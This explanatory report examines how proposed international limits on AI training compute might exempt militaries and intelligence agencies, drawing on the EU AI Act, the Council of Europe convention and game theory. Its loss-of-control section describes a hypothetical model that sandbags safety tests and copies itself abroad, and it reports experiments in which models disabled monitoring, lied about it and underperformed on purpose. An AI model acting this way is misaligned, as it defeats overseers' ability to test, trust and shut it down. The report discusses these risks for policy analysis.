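# Military and intelligence exemptions from international limits on AI training

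## What is a military exemption from a limit on AI training?

A military exemption from a limit on AI training frees a state's armed forces or intelligence agencies from a limit that binds everyone else in the country, or from the inspections that enforce it. No such international limit exists yet, but several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree not to train, or let anyone on their territory train, an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Existing rules on AI, including the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, exclude military work, and a treaty that limits training might well do the same.

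### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers. The model processes an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the work into stages. Pre-training comes first and gives the model its broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the parameters to fit the model for a particular use, for instance by training it on a large collection of medical scans or by rewarding it for correct answers. An army could post-train an existing model on its own intelligence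 reports. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question, and does not change the parameters.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to produce the model Grok 4, about 500 times what the sixteen chips would perform in two years. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

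### Why the proposals limit computation

People who want a training limit fear something that a model might be able to do or might bring about. This is the limit's target capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to restrict capabilities directly, but they settle for restricting computation because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

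A rule against the capability itself would require testing a model that already exists, and by then it may be too late. Governments often learn of a capability only after training has ended or the model is in use, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, and someone could have stolen the model in the meantime.

Some AI abilities are hard to forecast because they don't grow smoothly as training runs get bigger, even though a model's average error falls smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it, with larger models more likely to succeed. Its experiments used ten versions of each of five small models, and traced sudden jumps in ability to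 the moment when a model learned which parts of its input to attend to. The largest of the five had 410 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more, so the result is suggestive at best for the models that a treaty would cover.

There is also evidence that some aspects of AI capabilities can be forecast. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts, with margins of error, of when during training a model develops one simple mechanism, which lets it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which test scores, under controlled conditions, follow a simple mathematical curve as training computation rises, but it also notes that post-training makes models with similar amounts of training computation differ widely. Inspectors are still far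 from being able to tell from the plans for a training run whether the resulting model could help design a pathogen.

A developer can, by contrast, calculate the size of a training run beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the planned time. But size is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between the two changes. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, what takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can get more out of a model without further training by using more computation on inference, and that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. Researchers still disagree over whether a limit should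 count post-training and inference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. The answer matters to a defence ministry, which may have little interest in training a model from scratch if it can adapt an existing one.

### What the limit is for

The right level for a limit depends on the capability it targets. Some harmful uses of AI need very little computation. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the computation behind one academic biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, such as the fake images, text and cloned voices used to flood the internet. A cap low enough to prevent this would also block the experiment. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that caps on the largest models target the wrong systems, because states and groups can get weaponizable AI from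 small, specialised systems, good data and widely available hardware. If this is right, a training limit is a poor tool against many weapons uses, regardless of who is exempt.

The other end is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals would make training illegal above a set amount of computation, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. All four aim to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced models, so much of the thousandfold difference is probably due to ignorance of where the danger begins.

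Two targets matter most for exemptions, and the first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way that they cannot stop or reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as a system operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition and separates adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine its overseers, from accidental ones, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. Adversarial cases are the main worry behind the strictest proposals.

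Suppose a laboratory that means no harm trains a model to do AI research, and training leaves the model with a goal that nobody intended. The model recognises safety tests and underperforms on them. The results reassure the laboratory, so it lets the model run experiments across a large data centre. From there, the model copies its parameters to rented machines abroad. The engineers notice and cut the power to the data centre, but the copies keep running, and nobody knows how many there are.

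The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a loss of human control would require a system with the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Some of this behaviour has appeared in experiments. Models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of what they did, and others have scored lower on tests of ability when told that high scores would restrict their use. The report judged in early 2026 that systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

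Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, and a limit would chiefly target non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. For example, a small violent sect with a rented laboratory and one half-trained biologist might use a capable model, stripped of its safeguards, to work out from their notes why their attempts to grow a dangerous virus keep failing. It is plausible that a model would know enough to do this, since OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is much less certain that such help would be enough, because a novice must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work by hand.

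Misuse risk also depends on who can access the model. The sect in the example would need a copy of the model or an account with the company that runs it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting thresholds for misuse risk based on estimates of expected harm that account for the conditions of a model's release.

A third possible target of a limit is military dominance by one state. Scher and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that someone controls could give its owner unrivalled military and economic power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the risks that might lead states to sign an agreement. A limit with this target would mainly restrict defence ministries, so exempting them would remove most of its effect.

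### Four ways to exempt a defence ministry

A treaty's central article might bar each party from carrying out, or allowing anyone in its jurisdiction to carry out, a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The limit would apply to pre-training and post-training but not to inference, and inspectors could enter any large data centre. Without an exemption, a defence ministry would be in the same position as a company. It could run its existing models without restriction, and could train new models or post-train existing ones up to the limit.

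One way negotiators could loosen the limit is an exemption by purpose, which takes military use out of the treaty's scope. A defence ministry could then lawfully train a model for defence with 10^25 FLOP, or 10^27. So could a company under contract to the ministry, because the exemption depends on what the model is for, not who trains it. A model for the ministry's payroll would still be subject to the limit. This distinction is hard to apply because the most capable models are dual-use, meaning they are fit for both civilian and military work. The same model can draft letters, write software and plan the supply of an armoured division, so the ministry can largely decide whether it is exempt by declaring its purpose when training starts.

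An exemption by actor names an institution, such as a defence ministry, that the treaty does not bind. The ministry may train models of any size for any purpose, even payroll. A company that trains a model above the limit for the ministry, in the company's own data centre, still breaks the treaty unless the clause also names contractors. That could constrain the ministry, since five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If its contractors were not exempt, the ministry would have to build or take over a data centre before it could make much use of the exemption for large training runs.

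Under an exemption from checking, the limit still applies to the defence ministry, but inspectors may not enter its buildings. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would be a breach, yet the other parties would have no agreed way to find out about it. They would have to rely on the ministry's word and whatever their own intelligence services could learn.

The most flexible version lets each state exempt itself by declaring that its security requires an exemption. Before the declaration, the ministry must keep to the same 10^24 FLOP limit as everyone else; afterwards, it may train whatever the declaration covers. If the state alone judges what its security requires and does not have to tell the other parties, the limit applies to the ministry only as long as the government wants it to. An expiry date or a duty to notify the other parties would make the clause narrower.

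Withdrawing from a treaty resembles declaring an exemption, but it is a more serious step because the state gives up its place in the treaty and alerts its rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a party leave if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision, and Finke recommends such a clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice. A state that declares an exemption remains a party and still benefits from the other parties' restraint.

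All four arrangements differ from secret cheating, even if the resulting model is the same. A ministry that cheats has to hide its chips, electricity supply and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip) if nobody tries to conceal them, though they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. By the arithmetic given earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. If the ministry is caught breaking its promise, the other parties can respond with sanctions or worse. A ministry with an exemption by purpose or by actor, or with a valid declaration, can buy chips and recruit engineers openly because it is not in breach. Exemption by checking comes closest to cheating, since a large run remains illegal but the state can lawfully refuse inspection.

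Whether a training limit with any of these clauses would be worth having depends on whether governments would refuse to sign without an exemption, and on how much of the limit's intended protection the exemption would remove.

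## How do existing AI laws and declarations exempt military and intelligence work?

The most detailed military exemptions in existing AI rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Neither these nor the looser UN, American and French initiatives of 2025 and 2026 limit how much computation anyone may use for training. They are therefore evidence of how governments usually draft such exemptions, but only weak evidence of how the same governments would treat a training limit.

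### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates AI mainly as a product. Companies that sell AI systems in the EU must meet requirements that depend on each system's risks. Companies that sell general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks, have separate duties. Article 2 defines what the Act covers. *Article 2 Scope*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, prints the article beside its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that help courts interpret it.

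Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the military exemption, has three paragraphs. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' legal powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A French intelligence agency or a company carrying out its tasks could rely on this.

The middle paragraph, which matters most in practice, exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because the exemption depends on purpose, it applies equally to arms manufacturers and armies. The words "in so far" mean that one use of a system can be exempt while the Act still covers another.

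The closing paragraph covers systems that nobody sells or deploys in the EU. For example, an American company might analyse satellite images on servers in Virginia and send the results to the Polish army. The Act would ordinarily apply to the company because the results are used in the EU, but the paragraph exempts it if that use is exclusively military.

Recital 24 shows what "exclusively" means in mixed cases. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains exempt. Without the word "exclusively", a company could avoid the Act by selling to a single military customer. An army may also buy a civilian product, adapt it and use it without falling under the Act. If a police force uses a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police force must ensure that the system complies.

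In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that the Act's check on military systems entering civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is still governed, since defence ministries impose procurement, certification and operational standards that suppliers must in effect meet. But those standards serve the ministries' purposes, and a system that meets them could still fall short of the Act's civilian requirements on data or documentation.

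It is also unclear who would notice such a move. The European Defence Fund, an EU programme, has put €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, an AI system for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Indra, the Spanish company that leads the project, also markets AI for civil infrastructure. A spokesperson for the European Commission told Besliu that the fund's role is limited to research and development, and no EU institution has authority to track what happens to the systems afterwards.

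Checking systems when they enter civilian use would work even less well for a training limit. A company can write missing documentation or run tests after a system is finished, but it cannot reduce the computation already used to train a model. If a civilian ministry wanted to use a model that an exempt programme had trained above the limit, a treaty could forbid that use or require the model's deletion, but it could not make the model compliant.

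### Does the exclusion reach general-purpose models?

The Act's closest equivalent to a training limit is a threshold for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but the Act does not limit how large a model the provider may train.

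It is unclear whether these duties apply to a military model, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) names only AI systems. In the Act, a system is the complete product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that generates the answers. Article 2(6), on scientific research, and Article 2(8), on development before a product reaches the market, both exclude "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently knew how to exclude models when they wanted to. They also exempted open-source systems in Article 2(12) and put a separate, narrower open-source exemption in the chapter on models, but that chapter contains no military exemption.

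A government could answer that a duty to tell the EU about a model built for its intelligence service interferes with its national security competences, which the opening paragraph of Article 2(3) protects without mentioning systems. It could add that the EU's founding treaties let a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Its practical argument would be that it is strange to exempt a targeting system and regulate the model inside it.

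Suppose a French company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP under contract to the defence ministry and offers it to nobody else. The ministry builds a system around the model to plan supply convoys. That system is clearly exempt, but whether the model is exempt is debatable. The Act treats any supply for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity as making a model available on the market, so the sale probably counts. The company must therefore notify the Commission and carry out the tests if the exclusion covers only systems, but not if national security competences displace those duties. The first reading fits the wording better, but the Commission could enforce it only by pursuing a defence contractor against the wishes of the contractor's government.

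The ministry can avoid the dispute by training the model itself. Article 2(8) keeps development outside the Act until a model reaches the market, and a model that stays in the ministry's data centre never does. Because the Act regulates what companies sell, questions about who trained a model and how large it is hardly arise when a ministry builds its own.

Suppose the company also sells the same model to banks. The duties for models then apply in full, even though the ministry is a customer too. The ministry receives a model that its maker has tested, then post-trains it on intelligence reports. The exclusion covers use "with or without modification", so the Act doesn't require anyone to test the ministry's version, even if the post-training has weakened the model's safeguards.

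Which of these cases would be common depends partly on money. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that developers who supply both markets will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that building solely for national security would be profitable, and suggests that the exception may be more of a power play than a rule that anyone uses. But Recital 24 does not require two products, since a company may sell one compliant system to everybody. With large models, it is cheaper to train one for all customers and then post-train a version for the army.

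That reasoning holds as long as companies are free to train the largest models. If a treaty limited training, companies could not train models beyond the limit, and a ministry that wanted a more capable model would have a reason to commission one. An exemption could therefore become valuable under a treaty, even though it is barely worth using under the AI Act.

### The Council of Europe convention

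The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, works mainly on human rights. Its convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By default the convention binds public authorities and the companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Article 3 makes exemptions for national security, research and development, and national defence, each on different terms.

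Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, where human rights treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate.

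According to the same report, activities involving dual-use systems are exempt only insofar as they relate to national security, so work on a system intended for other purposes stays within the convention. If an intelligence agency and a tax office both use a translation model, the convention still covers the tax office's use.

Article 3(2) does not require a government to tell anyone that it is relying on the exemption, so the other parties would have no list of exempt intelligence programmes and no occasion to object. By contrast, a party must publicly declare how it will deal with private companies, though it may amend that declaration later.

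Article 3(4), the shortest exemption, states that matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. It sets no human rights condition and is not limited to particular activities. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which places defence outside the organisation's work. According to the Council of Europe's report, other international law continues to apply to military AI. If a programme could plausibly count as either defence or national security, such as one run by a military intelligence service, a government would do better to call it defence, because the defence clause has no conditions.

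Article 3(3) exempts research and development, whether civilian or military, and may matter more for training than the other two exemptions. It covers work on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, the convention can in principle cover building and fine-tuning a model, but most training happens before a system is made available. Even without the two security clauses, a defence ministry or a company could therefore train a very large model without the convention applying.

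The convention exempts the French company's military model because it is a defence matter. The government can choose to exempt a similar model for an intelligence agency. The version for banks would come under the convention once it was available for use, on the terms set by the relevant declaration. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would meet the requirements for companies by applying the AI Act, so European companies that supply armies keep the Act's military exemption.

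The convention was not yet in force in late November 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but not China or Russia. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October, and its list for November shows no others. Because the EU is not a member state, at least two of the three ratifications still needed must come from member states.

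### Who wanted the exemptions

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. Member states' governments added an exclusion for national security in later negotiations, and the final wording came out of the closing talks between the governments, the European Parliament and the Commission.

The governments wanted to get around *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Several of them had required telecommunications companies to keep customer data for the security services. The court held that the national security exception covers only what state bodies do themselves, so EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. Vogiatzoglou recounts that in 2021 the governments tried to extend the exception to private companies in a proposed regulation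 on electronic privacy. That regulation never became law, but the AI Act contains almost the same wording.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in Article 2(3) is deliberate, because an exception limited to purely governmental work might not cover a model that an agency buys from a company.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exception conflicts with the court's case law, which ranks above the Act, and that a future ruling could narrow it. Such a ruling is possible but far from certain. In the 2020 case, governments invoked national security to escape laws that already regulated the companies in question. With the AI Act, the legislature itself decided how far a new law should extend. A court might accept that decision, or it might hold that the opening reference to national security means what it has meant in earlier cases.

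The case law also defines national security in a way that is hard to apply in advance. National security covers serious threats to the essential functions of the state, such as terrorism, while "public security" covers the more general and permanent risk of disorder and serious crime. The court separates the two by how grave the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable. A company training a general-purpose model cannot know which kind of threat a customer will use it against, and treaty inspectors could not find out by looking at the chips.

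Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to the exception mostly because of what security services might do to people. Vogiatzoglou describes a fear that governments will call ordinary policing or border control a matter of national security and then deploy systems that interfere with human rights. The member states have no common definition of national security that would prevent this.

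In the talks on the convention, governments disagreed most vocally about whether it should cover companies. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities and private bodies acting for them. The result was the system of declarations. A training limit with a military exemption would require almost the opposite bargain, with governments binding companies strictly and leaving themselves freer. Some of the governments that would need to sign such a limit were reluctant to bind their companies even to general human rights principles.

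The push for a security exemption in the convention came at least partly from the EU. According to Babická and Giacomin, the Commission lobbied to explicitly exclude systems developed solely for national security and defence, so that the convention would match the exemption already in the AI Act. Because the convention allows almost no reservations (statements by which a state can opt out of part of a treaty when it joins), a government that wanted its intelligence agencies exempt had to get the exemption into the common text.

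Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, object to all three exemptions. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. It lets governments restrict certain rights if the restrictions have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society, and courts can check whether a government has met those conditions. In wartime it lets governments depart further from its rules, again within limits. Babická and Giacomin argue that the Council of Europe can protect human rights in military settings even though it has no authority over weapons, alliances or military operations. They also point out that an earlier draft covered design and development, and that the final research exemption lets developers build systems that violate rights before any control applies.

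The official reasons for the exemptions mostly concern which body should make the rules. Recital 24 bases the EU exemption on member states' sole responsibility for national security, the operational needs of security work, and the view that public international law is a better framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's defence clause comes from the organisation's statute. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors to the fact that it was negotiated as an international treaty within the Council.

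These reasons do not transfer easily to a training limit. States negotiating a new treaty have no founding statute that excludes defence, and they have often signed treaties that bind their armed forces. Other international law does not justify an exemption either. An army that uses AI to select targets is still subject to the law of armed conflict, and an agency that uses it for surveillance is still subject to human rights law. No comparable law governs the size of a training run, so an exempt programme would be subject to no international limit.

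The argument from operational needs would still apply, because a government might say that inspectors in a military data centre would learn its secrets. Legal competence also does not fully explain Article 2(3). The governments wanted private contractors exempt even after the court had said that EU law could apply to them, and they pushed for that wording more than once. They could well ask for a similar exemption in a treaty on AI training.

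### The White House, Paris and the United Nations

The newer initiatives are less binding, and some avoid the question of military and intelligence exemptions by imposing no obligations on the state. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

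These controls are promises made by companies, so the armed forces need no exemption from them. In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced a separate directive on AI in national security. It also notes that eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their technology on the military's classified networks. If a company in the accord audits a model and then supplies it to the military, the military benefits somewhat from the audit, much as a European ministry does when it buys a civilian model. The accord creates no such check on models that the military trains itself.

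Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without such limits, governments had no need for a military exemption, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves them room to keep military models away from outside testers.

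In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it. The resolution explicitly limits both to the non-military domain. The Assembly's first general resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, had the same restriction. The Assembly discusses military AI under separate resolutions that come from its disarmament committee.

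Governments kept military AI out of the remit of the UN's main scientific panel on AI. No founding rule obliged the General Assembly to do this, since it debates weapons and war every year. Governments excluded military AI even though the panel cannot inspect a data centre or set a limit, and its reports are meant to inform governments without prescribing policy. The panel therefore has no mandate to study how large military training runs are or what risks they carry, which negotiators would want to know before deciding whether to exempt them.

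## Why would governments want the exemption, and could they accept a limit without it?

Governments might want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from a training limit for five reasons: they fear a rival's secret programme, hope to gain a military advantage, want to protect secrets, want to preserve their sovereignty, or face pressure from agencies and suppliers. A state that only wants to keep inspectors away from its secrets could accept the limit if it were exempt from inspection. A state that wants better military models than anyone else would need an exemption from the limit itself.

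### What each motive requires

A government that does not want to train above the limit may still want an exemption in case a rival does so in secret. A large hidden site could cross the limit so quickly that other states might learn of the breach too late. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming first strike by a rival with advanced AI could provoke a preventive attack, even if such a strike is not technically possible. The same fear could persuade a government to keep a large training programme of its own.

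A government that fears cheating does not, however, need permission to train above the limit today. It could keep its chips and engineers, stay under the limit, and rely on a right to leave the treaty if a rival broke it. But a state that waited for proof might end up half a year behind if it had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends and then spend weeks or months on a very large training run.

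The hope of military advantage is harder to satisfy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", AI would upend the nuclear balance by revealing where submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or by making missile defence work. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the higher level is attainable, because an attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state risks less by falling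 behind than its generals may fear, though this is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

Only a full exemption would serve a government that seeks military advantage. If every party's military is exempt, the state with the most chips and engineers gains most, and American officials think that state is the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes it is behind has some reason to prefer a limit that binds every country's armed forces, including its own.

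A government that worries only about secrecy needs an exemption from checks, not from the limit itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has few uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that inspectors could hardly check one without seeing the other, along with military and economic secrets. An intelligence agency's training data alone might reveal which foreign networks it had broken into. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. That would help inspectors tell which systems were exempt, but it would not restrict what the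 exempt programmes trained. A government concerned only with secrecy might give up its exemption from checks if inspectors could confirm the size of a training run without seeing the data.

Governments might also object on grounds of sovereignty. Even a government with nothing to hide in its data centres might refuse to let foreigners decide how large a model its army may train. The US Department of Defense has resisted conditions even from an American supplier. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* recounts that the department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax its restrictions on some military uses of its models, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. But a state also exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and a right to withdraw lets it keep the final decision. Sovereignty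 therefore explains why governments would ask for an exemption better than it explains why they would reject a treaty without one.

Some of the pressure for an exemption would come from inside the state. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (May 2026) cited a Washington Post report that American spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate AI models. The White House's June directive on AI in national security told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Officials with such orders have a professional reason to oppose anything that slows the supply of these models.

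AI companies, as suppliers, have a less direct interest in the exemption. They would presumably oppose any training limit. If one were adopted anyway, military contracts would be their only lawful way to keep training larger models, so they would have a strong interest in an exemption that covered contractors. The evidence for this is thin so far. The defence journalist Patrick Tucker reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that technology companies were pitching ideas to the government to keep federal contracts flowing. That shows they value the contracts, but there has not yet been a training limit for them to lobby over.

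### Would governments stay out of a race?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the training-data supplier Scale AI, argue that governments will pursue advanced AI whatever companies agree among themselves. They reason that because no authority stands above states, each state has to look after its own security and none can risk falling far behind. Advanced AI has both civilian and military uses, so governments see it as a route to military dominance. They write that voluntary pauses by the industry, or attempts to keep governments out, "cannot change this reality".

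If they are right, a treaty that bound only companies would move the race into defence ministries, but that would not mean a treaty has to exempt those ministries. The three authors rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. A legal exemption would offer little protection against such sabotage, because rivals would fear what the model could do whether or not its training was lawful.

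Hendrycks and colleagues also supply the main premise for the opposite view. They write that if one state loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority, it puts the security of all states at risk. A leader who believed this would not want an exemption for rivals or for their own state, since the disaster could start in either's laboratories. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue similarly that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence look attractive, above all that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, also make the race self-defeating, because they imply a greater risk of war and of losing control.

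A leader can accept all of that and still race to build superintelligence. Someone who fears both the technology and a foreign rival may see the rival as the nearer danger and decide that the safest course is to build superintelligence first.

### The disagreement as a two-state game

A simple game shows how the two views differ. Suppose a treaty already binds companies, and two states, A and B, must each decide whether their militaries will train above the limit. Neither can see the other's choice in time to react. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

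| | B refrains | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by training and 3 by refraining. If B trains, A gets 2 by training and 1 by refraining. Training is better by one point either way, and B faces the same choice. Both states therefore train and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it represents the belief that AI brings military advantage but no worse danger. Trust does not help, since even a state that is certain its rival will refrain does better by training. A treaty would have to add a penalty larger than the one point a state gains by cheating.

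If training above the limit carries a 10% risk of a disaster that would hit both states, whoever caused it, and each state values that disaster at minus 20, the expected loss to each is 2. Subtracting 2 from both states' payoffs whenever one or both train above the limit gives a different game.

| | B refrains | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A trains** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

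If B refrains, A now does better by refraining too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B trains, A still does better by training, with 0 rather than −1, because if A refrained, the disaster might happen anyway and A would also have fallen behind. Mutual restraint and mutual training are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma, which is what Katzke and Futerman call the race for superintelligence. Each state wants to refrain if it can trust the other to do the same.

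The amount of trust A needs in B depends on how bad the risk looks. Training always gives A one point of military advantage. It adds to the danger only if B refrains, because B's training would already expose both states to the risk. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will refrain and *d* the expected loss from the shared risk. A should refrain if *p* × *d* is greater than 1. With an expected loss of 2, A needs to be more than 50% confident. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 40% has an expected loss of 8 and needs to be more than 12.5% confident. A leader who puts it at 2% has an expected loss of 0.4 and would do better to train even if B were certain to refrain.

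One leader's alarm is therefore not enough to sustain the treaty. If A's leader puts the chance of disaster at 10% and B's leader puts it at 2%, B will train regardless of what A does. Once A understands this, its best response is to train too, despite its fear of disaster. For the treaty to hold, each government has to believe that the other takes the risk seriously, which is difficult if the evidence of danger is classified.

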